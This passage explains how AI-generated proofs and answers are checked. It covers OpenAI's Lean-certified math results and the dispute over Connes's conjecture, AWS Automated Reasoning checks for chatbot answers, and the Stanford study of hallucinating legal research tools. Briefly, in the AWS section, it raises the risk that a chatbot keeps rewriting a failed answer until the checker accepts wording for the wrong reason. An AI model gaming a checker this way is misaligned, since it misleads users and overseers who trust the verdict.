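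Serious users make mistakes as well. Boris Alexeev admitted that he had posted proofs that relied on compiled code without knowing it.

The guidelines are in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, which asks five things of anyone who claims a proof:

1. Is the code in a proper Lean project? The project records which versions of Lean and its libraries the proof needs, and a loose file may stop working after the next update.
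2. Does the whole project compile without errors?
3. Does the build include the file with the main theorem? If not, Lean may never have checked it.
4. Does the proof use only the three standard axioms?
5. Does the theorem say what its author claims? Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems, and for a theorem that Mathlib does not state, a Lean expert has to confirm the match.

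## OpenAI's ten certified results: what a valid proof leaves open

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an unreleased version of its model Astra had found. Each result came with a Lean certificate, which is a set of definitions, statements and proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. The next day a paper claimed that one of the ten was wrong. The paper's objection was about the last question in the Lean community's guidelines, whether a formal theorem means what its author claims.

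### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. The problems include packing spheres in high dimensions and a lattice problem that matters for post-quantum cryptography. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then translated them into Lean. OpenAI also released the model's account of how it reached each proof. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the number of problems the model failed to solve. He put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, while OpenAI's current wording suggests about $2,000 for all ten.

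The certificates are strong by Lean's standards. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the certificates have no unproved steps and use only the three standard axioms. OpenAI also included settings for running comparator with a second kernel.

Kallel, a consultant, and El Louadi, a management academic in Tunis, are not specialists in the mathematics and take no side on it. They separate three questions that people often merge when they call a proof "verified":

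- Validity: does the formal statement follow from the axioms and definitions? Lean's kernel checks this.
- Match: does the formal statement mean the question that mathematicians asked? This takes a reader who knows both the subject and Lean.
- Importance: is the result new, and does it matter? Referees and the wider field decide this over time.

A formal statement can fail to match the intended one even in careful work. The Flyspeck project formalized a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Part of the argument limits the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r. According to a 2017 note cited by Kallel and El Louadi, the constant c in the published argument could vary between packings, but the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. Lean would accept a valid proof of either version.

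Mathematicians soon disputed the importance of some of OpenAI's results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller complains that the sphere-packing proof presents as new an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. Francesco Fournier-Facio found that the key step of a result in group theory combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, but later corrected this claim. Lean cannot detect a missing citation, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it first.

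### Connes's conjecture and the counterexample

The disputed result concerns a conjecture the mathematician Alain Connes made around 1980. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build another structure, its group von Neumann algebra, which keeps only some information about the group.

Two groups of four operations show how this happens. One consists of moving the hand of a four-hour clock, and the other of flipping either, both or neither of two light switches. The clock hand takes four one-hour moves to return to its start, but doing any switch operation twice restores the switches, so the groups are different. Yet both have the same algebra, which amounts to lists of four numbers, added and multiplied entry by entry.

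Connes conjectured that the algebra does determine the group if the group meets two conditions. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, states the first, called ICC. The group must be infinite, and every element x except the identity (the operation that does nothing) must have infinitely many conjugates, the elements gxg⁻¹ for all g in the group. The clock and the switches fail this condition because their groups are finite. The second condition is Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, if a group with this property acts on a space and barely moves some vector, it must leave some nonzero vector unmoved.

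A counterexample needs two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. Zhou (2026) explains OpenAI's construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Each group combines an abelian group D, in which the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter, with a group H that acts on D.

1. In the first group, every element of D returns to the identity after at most two repeats, as with the switches. In the second, some elements need four, as with the clock.
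2. No element of H except the identity ever returns to the identity, so any element that needs four repeats must belong to D. Only the second group has such elements, so the groups are different.
3. The algebra depends on D only through a space of points on which H acts. H acts in the same way on both spaces, so the algebras are the same.

The construction also has to meet the ICC condition and have property (T), and this is what the critique disputed.

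### Two Lean files with opposite conclusions

J. L. Nielsen of the Center for Topological Physics wrote the critique. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that Nielsen had traced all 37,000 lines of the Lean code and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. According to Nielsen, the ICC lemmas concern a transformed version of the construction and do not cover the central elements of the original group. A central element commutes with every other element, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group with any central element besides the identity fails the ICC condition.

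Nielsen suggested three possible explanations. The code might define property (T) wrongly, prove the property for only part of the group and treat that as a proof for the whole group, or use a different group from the one in OpenAI's description.

Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a later version of the critique as compiling with "zero errors and zero sorry" and concluding that "The conjecture remains open". Both sides therefore claimed to have complete Lean proofs. Unless one of the proofs relies on a bug in Lean, they must concern different formal groups or use different definitions, because otherwise they would together prove a contradiction. Lean does not show which file differs from its author's description.

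Nielsen's second explanation is unlikely. Kallel and El Louadi found that OpenAI's formal statement explicitly requires ICC and defines it in the standard way. If the lemmas covered only part of the group, the kernel should have rejected the final theorem. The third explanation would be a problem for OpenAI's paper, but the conjecture would still be disproved, since a disproof needs only one pair of groups that is a counterexample, even if the paper describes that pair incorrectly. The definitions in the formal statement matter most.

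Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi question this restriction and leave it to experts to decide whether it is harmless. It should be harmless for a countable group. If such a group lacks property (T), countably many vectors are enough to generate a space that shows this, and the definition covers spaces of that size.

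Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. They also report that its text appeared machine-written and that the author's institution, a centre 梦晨 had placed at the University of Kansas, seemed to exist only as a website. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, the journalist Singal later looked into Jennifer Nielsen, who lists the same centre as an affiliation, and found that the centre appears to consist only of her. Doubts about the critique's origin are a reason to check it carefully, but they do not refute it, since outsiders have proved real theorems and a model generated OpenAI's arguments too.

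### Where the conjecture stands

The evidence now suggests that Connes's original conjecture is false, mainly because other counterexamples do not depend on OpenAI's code. Zhou had assembled a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. His groups use the same D and H and differ only in how H acts on D. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction, Lean checked selected parts, and Zhou revised and checked the argument. He thanks several mathematicians for comments, including Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom, whose work he cites. He also says, without expressing doubt, that OpenAI's groups meet both conditions.

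An undated manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another counterexample in ordinary mathematical prose. The elements of its first group are pairs (v, g), where v is a list of four whole numbers and g is a matrix from a particular group of 4 × 4 matrices. The proof of ICC has three cases. The simplest concerns elements (v, −I), where −I is the matrix that reverses every sign. With I for the matrix that changes nothing, conjugating by (m, I) gives:

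(m, I)(v, −I)(m, I)⁻¹ = (v + 2m, −I)

Each of the infinitely many choices of m gives a different conjugate, which a reader can check by hand. The proof of property (T) relies on known theorems and takes more expertise to check.

If any of these constructions is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's certificate is flawed. Weisstein's reference entry lists the conjecture as disproved. But a separate counterexample does not show that OpenAI's formal statement matches the conjecture, and no specialist seems to have published a detailed reading of that statement.

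Zhou adds that mathematicians had come to think the original conjecture was too broad. Houdayer has formulated a narrower version for a class of groups called higher-rank lattices, and these counterexamples leave it open.

### A short text that few people can check

People need to read only the statements in OpenAI's release, which are a small part of it. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

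The definitions are hard to check. The twelve statement files contain 218 local definitions, which OpenAI's model wrote instead of taking them from Mathlib. The Connes file has 22, including its own versions of ICC, property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra. The file on the lattice problem has 40, including its own definition of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Someone has to compare each definition with its usual meaning, and few people both know the subject and read Lean fluently.

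OpenAI's records list the review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the match, although they concede that someone may have read the statements. OpenAI says that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

Kallel and El Louadi expect the shortage of readers to get worse. Suppose the specialists in a field can spare 100 hours a year and reading one statement carefully takes 20. They can check five statements a year, however many AI systems produce. Lean also removes an accidental safeguard, because referees who rely on its kernel don't need to read the proof. Following a proof line by line requires a referee to understand its objects, and in doing so the referee may notice that the statement is wrong. Kallel and El Louadi propose that journals require a named expert to check each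 formal statement and give that person credit.

### Can a machine check the match?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the match cannot be fully mechanized, even in principle. They adapt an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988 about computer programs. A proof can establish that a program meets a formal specification, Fetzer argued, but not that a physical machine will behave as the specification describes. For mathematics the argument runs:

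1. Someone wants a machine to check that a formal statement S means the informal question Q.
2. The machine can compare only formal statements, so Q needs a formal version, S′.
3. Lean may be able to prove that S and S′ are equivalent.
4. Somebody still has to check that S′ means Q, which is the original problem again.

The regress ends only when someone judges, without a proof, that a formal statement means the question.

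No proof can establish the match on its own, but people can still gather good evidence for it. One way is to use shared libraries, where experts can examine a definition once and every later proof can use it. If an author prefers a local definition, Lean can check a proof that it is equivalent to the library's. Someone must still judge the library's definitions, but many users have reason to examine them and report mistakes.

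In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Singal, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in it a day later. Mathlib already had a statement of the hypothesis, which probably made the decision easier. In a newer field, Mathlib may lack the necessary definitions.

Independent re-formalization is another source of evidence. Two teams translate the same question separately, and Lean checks a proof that their versions are equivalent. If only one team has reversed a condition, the proof should fail. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams used the same model or learned the same misconception.

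Authors can also test definitions on known cases, though people still have to choose good tests. Suppose someone defines n as odd if n = k + 1 for some natural number k. Lean accepts this definition, but it also accepts a proof that 2 is odd, which exposes the mistake.

Kallel and El Louadi's stronger claim, that machines cannot do this work even in principle, does not follow from the regress. A mathematician who recognises Connes's conjecture in a Lean file also relies on judgement rather than derivation. A language model might learn to do the same, and researchers could measure how often it agrees with experts. The model would then belong to the trusted base, and it might make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement. Some people asked language models who was right about Connes's conjecture, which Kallel and El Louadi regard as a symptom of the shortage of experts.

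### The unit-distance result

Kallel and El Louadi contrast the Connes dispute with an OpenAI result from May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a suitable grid comes close to the maximum. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that the gain is about one per cent for every doubling of the number of points.

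Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a "short, digested, human-verified version" and traces the proof's main ideas to earlier work. The paper appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and other mathematicians quickly accepted the result. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the difference in reception to the experts who turned the model's output into an argument people could follow, which nobody had done for the Connes result.

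Part of that speed came from preparation, because OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast experts can check an AI proof without advance notice. It suggests, though, that developers can avoid some disputes by finding expert readers before they announce a result.

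The group-theory result from August also complicates the contrast, because experts engaged with it quickly even though it came from the same release as the disputed one. It shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Andreas Thom, who had co-written one of the papers behind the key step, summarised the argument publicly and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists follow-up papers that Thom wrote with colleagues in August and October. The formal statement needs only three local definitions, but it probably mattered more that Thom already knew the ideas and wanted to build on them.

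### Mismatches after August

The problem recurred with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a study of 6 October in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the printed paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Navier–Stokes problem may be solved, but mathematicians who read the paper will not learn the argument Lean checked.

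OpenAI published more manuscripts in October. Some of them lack formal proofs, so readers have to check their reasoning as well as the match.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. This is one part of a Millennium Prize problem. The other part is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code in November with their own assessment.

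A day later Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the prize problem does not accept a proof of a weak form of existence unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form and that its claim to have solved part of the problem is "extremely misleading". His objection does not depend on any error in the proof. He could make it quickly because he could compare the result with the official description.

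## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: a policy document as axioms

Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The service is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications that use language models, and became generally available in August 2025. It is probably the closest product on sale to the kind of axiom filter that TMM-AI proposes for ordinary text.

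Company rules suit this approach better than most subjects. An employee qualifies for parental leave largely because the company's handbook grants it, whereas Mars has no rings regardless of what anyone writes. The handbook's rules can therefore serve as axioms, much as the rules of chess do. Once someone supplies the facts about the employee, a proof can settle whether they qualify.

### From a handbook to formal rules

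The customer first uploads a document, such as an HR handbook. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the service turns it into a set of variables and a set of rules. Each variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. AWS's parental-leave example has three variables:

- isFullTime (true or false)
- tenureMonths (a whole number)
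- eligibleForParentalLeave (true or false)

The rule is that employees who work full-time and have been with the company for more than 12 months are eligible. The service writes it in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logical formulas that puts each operator before the things it applies to:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The symbol => means "if … then".

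Cyc's staff wrote their axioms by hand, but in Amazon's system a language model writes the first draft. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

A person can then review the draft. AWS supplies a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. For reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB, the software uses templates to put the rules into simple English, so that no language model can add mistakes. Reviewers can also write sample questions and answers with the verdicts they expect, or judge whether situations generated by the software should be possible.

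AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that identifies the changes needed for the rules to pass the customer's tests. This saves work, but rules that pass every test can still be wrong in cases nobody tested.

### What a satisfiability solver does

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables. They separate the premises (the facts of the case) from the claims to be checked. A satisfiability solver then compares the claims with the rules.

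A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values of the variables that make every formula in a set true. If such values exist, the formulas are satisfiable. A hundred true-or-false variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one. A typical solver instead picks a value for one variable, works out what this forces the others to be, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Each contradiction can rule out a huge number of combinations at once. AWS uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which also handles arithmetic, so it can reject a combination that needs one number to be both above 12 and below 10.

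To prove a claim, the solver looks for a way in which the claim could be false. An and colleagues' definitions amount to three tests:

1. Can the rules and the premises all be true together? If not, the verdict is "impossible".
2. Can the rules, the premises and the claim all be true together? If not, the claim contradicts the rules and is "invalid".
3. Can the rules and the premises be true while the claim is false? If not, the claim follows from them and is "valid".

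If the answer to all three is yes, the claim is "satisfiable", which means that the rules and premises leave it open.

Without the first test, contradictory rules would make every claim valid, as the contradictory axioms about Mars did. An and colleagues found a contradiction in the rules that the software had extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The software did not link the exceptions to the refusal, and produced two rules without exceptions. When someone asked about a passenger denied boarding, one rule granted a refund and the other refused it, so the service returned "impossible" and identified both rules.

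The solver can also find possibilities that people and language models overlook. In An and colleagues' example, a park charges seniors $35.75 in the low season, and a chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. But the park sells credits at a discount. Using them reduces the senior discount, but with 15 credits the total is $35.34. The solver found this combination, so the answer did not pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

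### Parental leave: a right answer, a wrong one and an incomplete one

Suppose an employee writes, "I work full-time and have been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. The translation sets isFullTime to true and tenureMonths to 18, and the claim is that eligibleForParentalLeave is true. The solver searches for a combination of values that makes the claim false. It finds none, because the employee works full-time and 18 is more than 12, so the rule forces eligibility to be true. The verdict is "valid".

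If the chatbot tells the same employee no, the claim is that eligibleForParentalLeave is false. The rule again requires that variable to be true, so the verdict is "invalid". The service returns the rule that the answer breaks, and the application can pass that rule to the chatbot and ask for a new answer.

Now suppose the employee mentions the 18 months but not the full-time job, and the chatbot answers yes. The solver finds two situations that fit the rule:

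- The employee works full-time and is eligible.
- The employee works part-time and is not eligible.

The service returns the verdict "satisfiable" along with both situations. Comparing them shows what information is missing, and the application can then ask whether the employee works full-time.

A fourth case is less obvious. The chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months' service that she is eligible. Most people would call this wrong, but the solver leaves it open. The rule states who is eligible and says nothing about anyone else, so it does not exclude an employee with three months' service. To reject the answer, the policy needs a second rule, that only full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible:

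```
(=> eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
```

People often read "only" into a rule. An and colleagues do so in their instructions to language models for a comparison. In their example policy, employees with "1+ year" of service get parental leave, and they class a "yes" to someone with three months as invalid. "1+ year" also seems to include an employee with exactly 12 months, whom "more than 12" excludes. A reviewer has to notice such differences.

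### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which launched the service, gives no data or method for the figure in its title. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the researchers' paper that November and claimed more than 99% "soundness". An and colleagues' later version gives the details. Soundness here does not have its usual meaning in logic:

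soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents with human-labelled answers. They made some answers faulty by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve, including answers to questions that the documents do not settle. They ran each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the software extracted from the documents.

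| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| AWS, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

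In its strictest setting, the service failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. This number includes verdicts such as "satisfiable" and "ambiguous", so not all of these answers were marked wrong. The service's accuracy, measured as the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

Soundness is an easy measure to score well on because every refusal to approve counts as a success. A filter that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this test, since only a third of the answers were faulty. The measure rewards abstention, as An and colleagues acknowledge, but they chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. A user who sees the word "valid" wants to know how often approved answers are faulty. On this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were, or about one in 18.

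The logic-based checks showed no large advantage over language-model judges. With a single translation, the service approved fewer correct answers than the judges and almost as many faulty ones. Requiring three translations to agree cut the faulty approvals to 10, but the service then approved fewer than half as many correct answers as the judges. The stricter setting may suit a bank, where one wrong promise about a loan can be expensive, better than a shop's returns desk.

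The researchers also warn that the errors they generated mechanically may differ from those chatbots make. They have not published their modified dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

Reviewing the rules seems to help. After people spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules, the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the number of faulty answers it approved fell from two to none. But the test had only 18 faulty answers, and a service that approved one faulty answer in ten would still approve none of the 18 about 15% of the time. The researchers also held back only a third of the test questions, so the other two-thirds may have influenced the corrections.

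An answer that fails the check can also be rewritten and checked again. Using policies from six businesses, An and colleagues gave the service's feedback to a language model and had it rewrite the failed answers. After three rounds, the share that the service approved had risen from 9% to 46%. However, the same service judged the rewrites, and a chatbot that keeps rewriting until it passes might find wording that the checker accepts for the wrong reason.

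### Why translation is the weak step

AWS tells customers that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation may contain errors. If the rules are right and a test still fails, it advises them to check the translation. The variable descriptions matter most. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24 months, so AWS recommends spelling out the conversion in the description.

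The service tries to catch translation errors by comparing translations from several language models. The solver checks whether the resulting formulas mean the same thing, and the confidence score is the share of models that agree. In the researchers' test, requiring three translations to agree instead of using one reduced the faulty approvals from 27 to 10. The solver and the rules stayed the same, so bad translations probably caused many of the 17 eliminated approvals. The remaining ten could come from faulty rules or from misreadings that all three translations shared.

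In *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, Farrugia and Dingli (2026) measured translation accuracy directly. They took formulas produced by LogicLLaMA, an existing small language model trained to turn English into logic, and compared them with correct ones. Their "logical equivalence" score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for a formula with nearly the right structure.

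The average score was 0.853 on FOLIO, a standard logic benchmark, and 0.801 on 50 medical claims. Simple statements such as "All beta-blockers reduce heart rate" scored very high, but claims about drug interactions averaged only 0.479. The averages include partial credit, so they overstate how useful the translations are to a checker, which needs the whole formula to be right. Only 44.9% of the FOLIO translations and 42.0% of the medical ones were fully equivalent to the correct formula.

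All the formulas were grammatical, so a solver would have accepted them without an error message. For example, the model translated "Propranolol is a beta-blocker" as "For every x, if x is propranolol, then x is a beta-blocker". This treats propranolol as a category rather than as the name of a single thing, and a fact stored in one form may not support a claim written in the other.

The study suggests that a translator can do well on a general benchmark and badly on the claims that a particular user cares about. Its numbers do not estimate the error rate of AWS's service. LogicLLaMA is much smaller than today's leading models, the study tested only six claims about drug interactions, and Farrugia and Dingli wrote the correct medical formulas themselves. AWS's models also have an easier task, because they match text to a fixed list of variables and do not have to express "every" or "some".

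Some sentences have no single correct translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a language model may "silently commit to one reading among several". For example, Ryanair's policy says passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who flew anyway, and only the airline can settle the question.

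Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, at least one translation contains an error. But equivalent formulas could both contain the same misreading, so someone still has to judge whether the logic matches the original sentence, as with the Lean certificates.

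### Byron Cook's case for the checks

Byron Cook, an AWS vice president and one of the paper's researchers, makes the case for such tools in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025). He argues that hallucination is fundamental to how language models work and helps them connect distant ideas, but that it does harm where truth matters, such as in software that sends money, where a mistake is hard to undo. In such cases he wants proofs instead of probabilities, and he values a solver's ability to return "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

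Cook limits his claim to subjects for which people can write down axioms, such as tax law or eligibility for family leave. He would distrust axioms about what makes a poem good, or a logical proof that his furnace will never break. His argument is reasonable for the subjects he includes, because the solver found the cheap park ticket that two language models missed, and anyone can inspect the rules behind its verdicts.

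He also describes logical tools as inexpensive to run, which is often true of the solver, but the service also needs language models for translation. An and colleagues report that three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average and add to the cost of each check.

In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Cook repeated the 99% figure but said two of the biggest challenges are translation and getting people to agree on rules and what they mean. Even inside Amazon, teams working out the details of AWS's own policies found subtle contradictions. He added that the search for proofs will always be hard to scale, because some problems take enormous computing time and no program can solve others.

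### Claims that the rules do not cover

The service separates statements that follow from the customer's rules from those that do not, though Cook describes it, less exactly, as separating true statements from untrue ones. Suppose the law grants leave after six months, but the company's handbook still requires more than twelve and the policy includes the "only" rule. If a chatbot tells a full-time employee who has worked there for eight months that she cannot take leave, the service would mark the answer valid, although she has a legal right to the leave. It would also approve homeopathic claims if a shop uploaded them as rules.

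The premises may also be false. The 18 months in the parental-leave example came from the employee's own message. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service validates exactly the text it receives, even if someone has manipulated it. An application that needs the employee's real length of service has to look it up in the company's records.

The service gives no verdict on text that matches none of the policy's variables. In AWS's example, a student writes that he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may call the statement valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, which AWS tells developers to treat as a warning.

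The same gap could let through a fabricated source. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells an employee that she is eligible for leave, then adds that a Harvard study found parental leave doubles productivity. The study does not exist. The leave policy has no variables for studies, so the service can confirm the first claim and flag the second as untranslated. The service never blocks an answer, so a developer whose program looks only for "valid" would release both claims.

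Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even with perfect rules and translations, a solver can approve misleading statements, because people often infer more from a statement than it logically implies. For example, "Full-time employees with 18 months' service can take parental leave" follows from the rule, so a solver would approve it. But an employee with 14 months' service could conclude that she has to wait another four months, when she is already eligible. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for misleading conclusions after the solver has finished, because these models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

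## Legal research tools and other systems tied to curated sources

A legal research tool answers lawyers' questions from a large collection of court decisions, statutes and commentary. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market. Both began pairing language models with their collections in late 2023.

The collection is the truth layer in these tools. Users can follow each citation in an answer to a document, which matters to lawyers because ordinary chatbots invent cases. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing several that ChatGPT had made up. Unlike Amazon's service, these tools do not translate the collection into formal rules, so no solver can prove that an answer follows from it.

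### From a question to a cited answer

The tools use retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for the documents in the collection.
2. It selects the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question, often with the help of a keyword search.
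3. It places passages from these documents in the prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. With retrieval, the model can copy the year from the record instead of guessing it.

These four steps do not force the model to follow the passages, though some products add checks. LexisNexis, for example, says every prompt goes through at least five "checkpoints", but it has published little about how they work.

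Law is also a hard subject for retrieval. Two passages can read almost alike even when only one applies in the user's state. Old decisions stay in the collection after later courts overrule them, because lawyers need the history. An overruled decision accurately records what a court once ruled but is a bad source for current law.

### The Stanford study

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Yale, tested these claims in the spring of 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions afterwards to suit the results:

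- 80 were general research questions, including some from preparation for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because appeals courts disagreed or a court had overturned a case.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight on its way to someone's solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

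The researchers put the questions to three legal tools and to GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that does not support it, which they call "misgrounded". Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is wrong. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate, because that case established the right. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is misgrounded, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. The researchers classed a "yes" without any citation as incomplete, along with refusals, because it makes no false claim about a source.

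This standard is stricter than faithfulness. An answer that accurately reports an overruled decision is faithful to its source, but the study counts it as a hallucination if the answer presents the decision as current law. The results therefore depend on the search as well as the model.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
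| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it left questions unanswered. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. The direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw had more chances to make a mistake. In several answers, Westlaw also stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out cases that Westlaw marks as overruled. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong lacked the citations a lawyer would need to check them.

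LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations was true only in a narrow sense. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case and linked to it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still keep the promise.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by the company's lawyers, not court decisions. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong tool for the questions. The objection was fair, and the company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical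 Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied again through Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, who wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford questions included types that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. He also noted that the product had carried a warning about possible inaccuracies since its launch.

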